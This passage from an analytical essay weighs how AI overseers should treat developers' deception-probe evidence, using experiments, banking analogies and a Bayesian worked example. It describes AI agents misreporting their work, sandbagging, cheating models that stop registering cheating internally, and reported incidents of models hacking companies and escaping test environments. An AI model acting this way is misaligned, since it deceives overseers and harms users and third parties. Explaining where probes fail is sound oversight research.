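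A second method helps more when it misses different cases from the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30% of deceptive AI models and a probe misses 50%. If the misses are independent, only 15% of the deceptive models escape both. If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 30% still escape and the probe adds nothing. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the probe catches the models that the tests miss, and can't work this out from the probe's overall accuracy.

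Another worry is that internal evidence can make a weak safety claim look scientific. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested how an AI auditor, a small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, handles such evidence. The auditor wrote reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same and changed only the supporting evidence. Some reports were based on notes on the text, and others on readings from inside a second AI model that had processed the passage. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

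| Evidence supplied with the passage | Claims tied to the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readings | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Yoo also gave the auditor internal readings that belonged to a different passage. The auditor cited them almost as often as the correct ones, 9.65 times per report versus 10.13. Of the 60 reports, 39 were largely right about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only the conclusions would have found most of these reports convincing.

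The auditor was a small AI model reading policy texts, so human experts judging a deception probe may do better. Even so, the experiment suggests an inexpensive check: overseers could sometimes give their reviewers a reading from the wrong AI model and see whether anyone objects. Combining internal readings with evidence from the text scored highest for usefulness, which fits Nanda's view of internal methods as one part of a larger set.

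### Who should measure

The third premise is partly about timing. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. An AI model with access to a company's code and training systems can do damage during such a period, when often only the developer can measure the model. Developers can also repeat a measurement after every update. Brundage and colleagues point out that an outside audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

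Brundage and colleagues are also the best-known opponents of leaving safety checks to developers. They say outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. Public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld a negative finding. They want contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But even they did not expect that outside auditors could study an AI model's internals thoroughly before 2027.

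The two positions can be reconciled. A developer could run its probe on planted lies that an evaluator wrote, at a threshold the evaluator fixed, and the evaluator could score the results. The third premise supports only having the developer run the computation.

Another objection to accepting developers' own results is that a developer who gets credit for an in-house measurement has less reason to let outsiders make one. An overseer could reduce this problem by giving more credit to results that an evaluator has reproduced, and by setting a date after which it will accept no others. The premise describes who has access now, so a rule that depends on it should not be permanent.

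### Whether overseers can catch error and shading

Defenders of the fourth premise can point to banking, where inspectors found thousands of faults in risk models, and to tools such as planted cases and settings filed in advance. The main objection comes from Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC, the regulator of America's national banks, from 2021 to 2025. He argues that a bank can take a failed risk model apart like a mechanical watch and repair it, but that nobody can yet do this with a large language model. He makes this argument in the Risk.net article *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, and in more detail in *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*.

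Hsu, writing about banks that use AI, argues that regulators should not insist that a bank understand the AI model's internals, as long as the bank can see enough to correct mistakes. For example, a bank could split a money laundering investigation into ten prompts, such as one to summarise the transaction and another to check it against a list of warning signs. If the final report is wrong, a reviewer can find the step that failed and rewrite that prompt. Hsu also recommends reading the model's written reasoning, though he accepts that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

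His objection applies to only some of the errors in activation-based evidence. A linear probe is a short formula, even though the AI model it reads is not. When the code for the 2025 deception probe set the threshold wrongly, other researchers traced the error to a single step. Overseers can find such errors much as bank inspectors do. But if the calculation is correct and the probe still misses a lie, there may be no faulty step to correct. The overseer can then only stop accepting the probe for lies of that kind. This is close to what Hsu recommends, because it requires the overseer to know when the probe fails but not why.

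Being able to examine how a risk model works also protects no one unless someone does it in time. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that, before the 2008 crisis, banks' risk models underestimated how strongly losses would move together under stress. The banks could have examined those assumptions, but the models still "confidently produced wrong results."

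Hsu argues more broadly, in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), that it is a mistake to treat AI as "close enough" to what existing rules cover. His example is the AAA credit rating, which markets and regulators applied to ordinary company bonds and to complicated mortgage securities as if the risks were the same. An overseer would repeat this mistake if it gave the same weight to two probes with an AUROC of 0.95, one tested on lies that an AI model was told to tell and the other on lies that it had learned to conceal.

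Hindsight can also make a method look better than it is. After the sandbagging game ended, Taylor and colleagues found several internal methods that seemed promising, but by then they knew which AI models were underperforming. They warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have won the game. Similarly, if a developer examines a known incident and finds a signal its probe could have detected, that is not strong evidence that the probe would have caught the incident without hindsight.

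The fourth premise is sound for mistakes in calculation. It is plausible for shading if the developer files its settings in advance and the overseer can see every run. It is weakest for lies unlike any of the planted cases, because neither the developer nor the overseer may learn that the probe missed them.

### Four rules applied to one case

An overseer could refuse activation-based evidence, accept it only as a warning, accept it alongside other evidence but give it less weight, or accept it as sufficient. To see how these rules differ, consider a hypothetical developer that wants to release an AI coding agent. In 194 of 200 outside tests, the agent reports accurately on its own work. In the other six, it reports running checks that it never ran. These false reports could be lies or careless errors, and the overseer estimates a 30% chance that the agent deliberately lies about its work.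 The developer then reports that its probe of the agent's activations found no deception.

If the agent is honest, the probe has a 95% chance of giving this result. If the agent lies and the probe works on lies of this kind, the chance is only 10%. If the agent lies and the probe does not work on such lies, the chance is again 95%. The overseer thinks it is equally likely that the probe works and that it doesn't, so for a lying agent the chance of a clean result is

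0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 95% = 52.5%

By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent lies, given a clean result, is

(0.3 × 0.525) / (0.3 × 0.525 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

Suppose the overseer allows general release below 10% and restricted release, with human review, between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, it holds the agent back until the developer has investigated.

| Rule | Probe reports no deception | Probe reports deception |
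|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 30%, restricted release | 30%, restricted release |
| Warning only | 30%, restricted release | 80%, held back |
| Discount | 19%, restricted release | 80%, held back |
| Sufficient | 4%, general release | 89%, held back |

Refusing all internal evidence is simple, and it prevents developers from gaining from a probe that makes their system look safer than it is. Stanovsky and colleagues take a similar position on benchmark scores. They would require human oversight for every high-risk use, regardless of the scores, and audit what the system does in practice. But an overseer with this policy on internal evidence must also ignore evidence of danger. In this case, it would release an agent that is probably lying.

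Under the last rule, the overseer assumes that the probe works on every kind of lie. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the hope behind such a rule, that looking inside AI models might let developers systematically block every jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards). He was writing about what better methods could achieve, not about current probes. Smith and colleagues describe a shortage of confirmed cases, which makes the assumption unsafe at present.

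A clean probe result could also be correct and still mislead the overseer. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a commentary on the 2026 incidents, cites research by the organisation FAR.AI in which AI models trained to cheat for higher scores stopped representing the cheating internally as deception. If the coding agent had learned to treat skipping checks as normal, a good deception probe might correctly detect nothing, and customers would still receive untested software. The six false reports should therefore count against the agent whatever the probe finds.

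The discount rule and the warning-only rule lead to the same decision here, except that under the discount rule the overseer might ask for slightly less human review, subject to any minimum it has set. The rules differ in borderline cases. If the overseer had started at 15%, a clean result under the discount rule would have lowered its estimate to about 9% and allowed general release. A developer also gains most from shading the result in such cases.

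The discount is hard to set because it depends on the chance that the probe works on this kind of lie. If that chance were 90% instead of 50%, a clean result would lower the overseer's estimate from 30% to 8%, and the agent could go on general release. If it were 20%, the estimate would fall only to 26%. Tests on varied planted lies can narrow this range but can't remove the guesswork. Even so, the discount rule is closest to Nanda's position and to good reporting practice. Delaney and colleagues list internal readings as one of several kinds of evidence about an AI model's motives, alongside tests that tempt it to misbehave and logs of actual misbehaviour.

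### When a developer reports against itself

An alarm deserves more weight than a clean result even if the developer is completely honest. In the example, an alarm raises the overseer's estimate by 50 percentage points, while a clean result lowers it by 11. The weight an alarm deserves also depends less on guesses about whether the probe works on this kind of lie. Even if the chance that it works is only 20%, an alarm raises the estimate to 65%.

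Selective reporting widens the gap. Suppose that whenever its probe raises an alarm, the developer has a 40% chance of discarding the result and reporting a clean one from another probe. The chance of a clean report is then 71.5% for a lying agent (52.5% + 0.4 × 47.5%) and 97% for an honest one (95% + 0.4 × 5%). After a clean report, the overseer's estimate of the chance that the agent is lying falls to 24% instead of 19%. A reported alarm still raises it to 80%, because the developer hides true and false alarms at the same rate, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

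This reasoning has limits. A developer might hide well-founded alarms more often than doubtful ones, which would make the reported ones less reliable. Some admissions also help a company, since a warning that its AI model is dangerously capable also advertises the model. And an internal alarm may not persuade anyone else. One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, who works on AI control, doubted that anyone could convince others of deception without behavioural evidence. An overseer should therefore treat an alarm as grounds for an immediate investigation and temporary limits, but seek confirmation before imposing lasting measures.

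A disclosure can also combine an unwelcome fact with a comfortable explanation. Anthropic's July 2026 report on its cybersecurity incidents described them as mainly operational failures, an explanation the company revised in September. An overseer would have been right to believe the facts in the July report at once and to check the explanation. Anthropic later agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

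A serious drawback of the warning-only rule is that a developer can only lose by measuring. In the example, the probe has about an 18% chance of raising an alarm. If an alarm delays the release by eight weeks, running the probe delays it by an average of 1.4 weeks, and a clean result brings no benefit. A developer that cared only about its release date would not run the probe. Real developers have other reasons to measure, such as fixing faults before customers find them, but the rule would still discourage measurement.

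Discouraging disclosure can also reduce measurement at other companies. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and that search found Anthropic's first three incidents. OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If OpenAI had expected a heavy penalty for speaking up, Anthropic might have found its incidents much later.

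One remedy is to give a clean result a little credit. In the example, getting approval about 1.7 weeks sooner after a clean result would offset the expected delay from an alarm. This is a practical reason to give a small, discounted credit rather than none, even if the overseer learns little from a clean result. The overseer should give the credit only to a probe that has just detected a good share of newly planted lies, because otherwise developers would favour probes that never raise an alarm.

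Alternatively, the overseer could make the measurement compulsory. A developer that skipped it would face the same delay as one whose probe raised an alarm, so it would gain nothing by skipping. This would require new rules in the United States. According to Delaney and colleagues, California's and New York's laws give developers considerable discretion over what they include in reports on internal use, so a developer may often be able to leave out an unwelcome reading.

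The overseer should also punish concealment much more heavily than the flaw. It can't promise to ignore reported flaws, since the risk to customers is the same however it learns of them, but it can limit its response to what that risk requires. Suppose a reported alarm sets the developer back eight weeks, and a concealed one sets it back a year if someone discovers it. Concealment then benefits the developer only if the chance of discovery is below 8/52, or about 15%. Automatic logs of every probe run and protection for staff who speak to evaluators would both raise that chance. A developer could still avoid having a result to report by never running the probe, so the penalty for concealment works only alongside a duty to measure or a reward for measuring.
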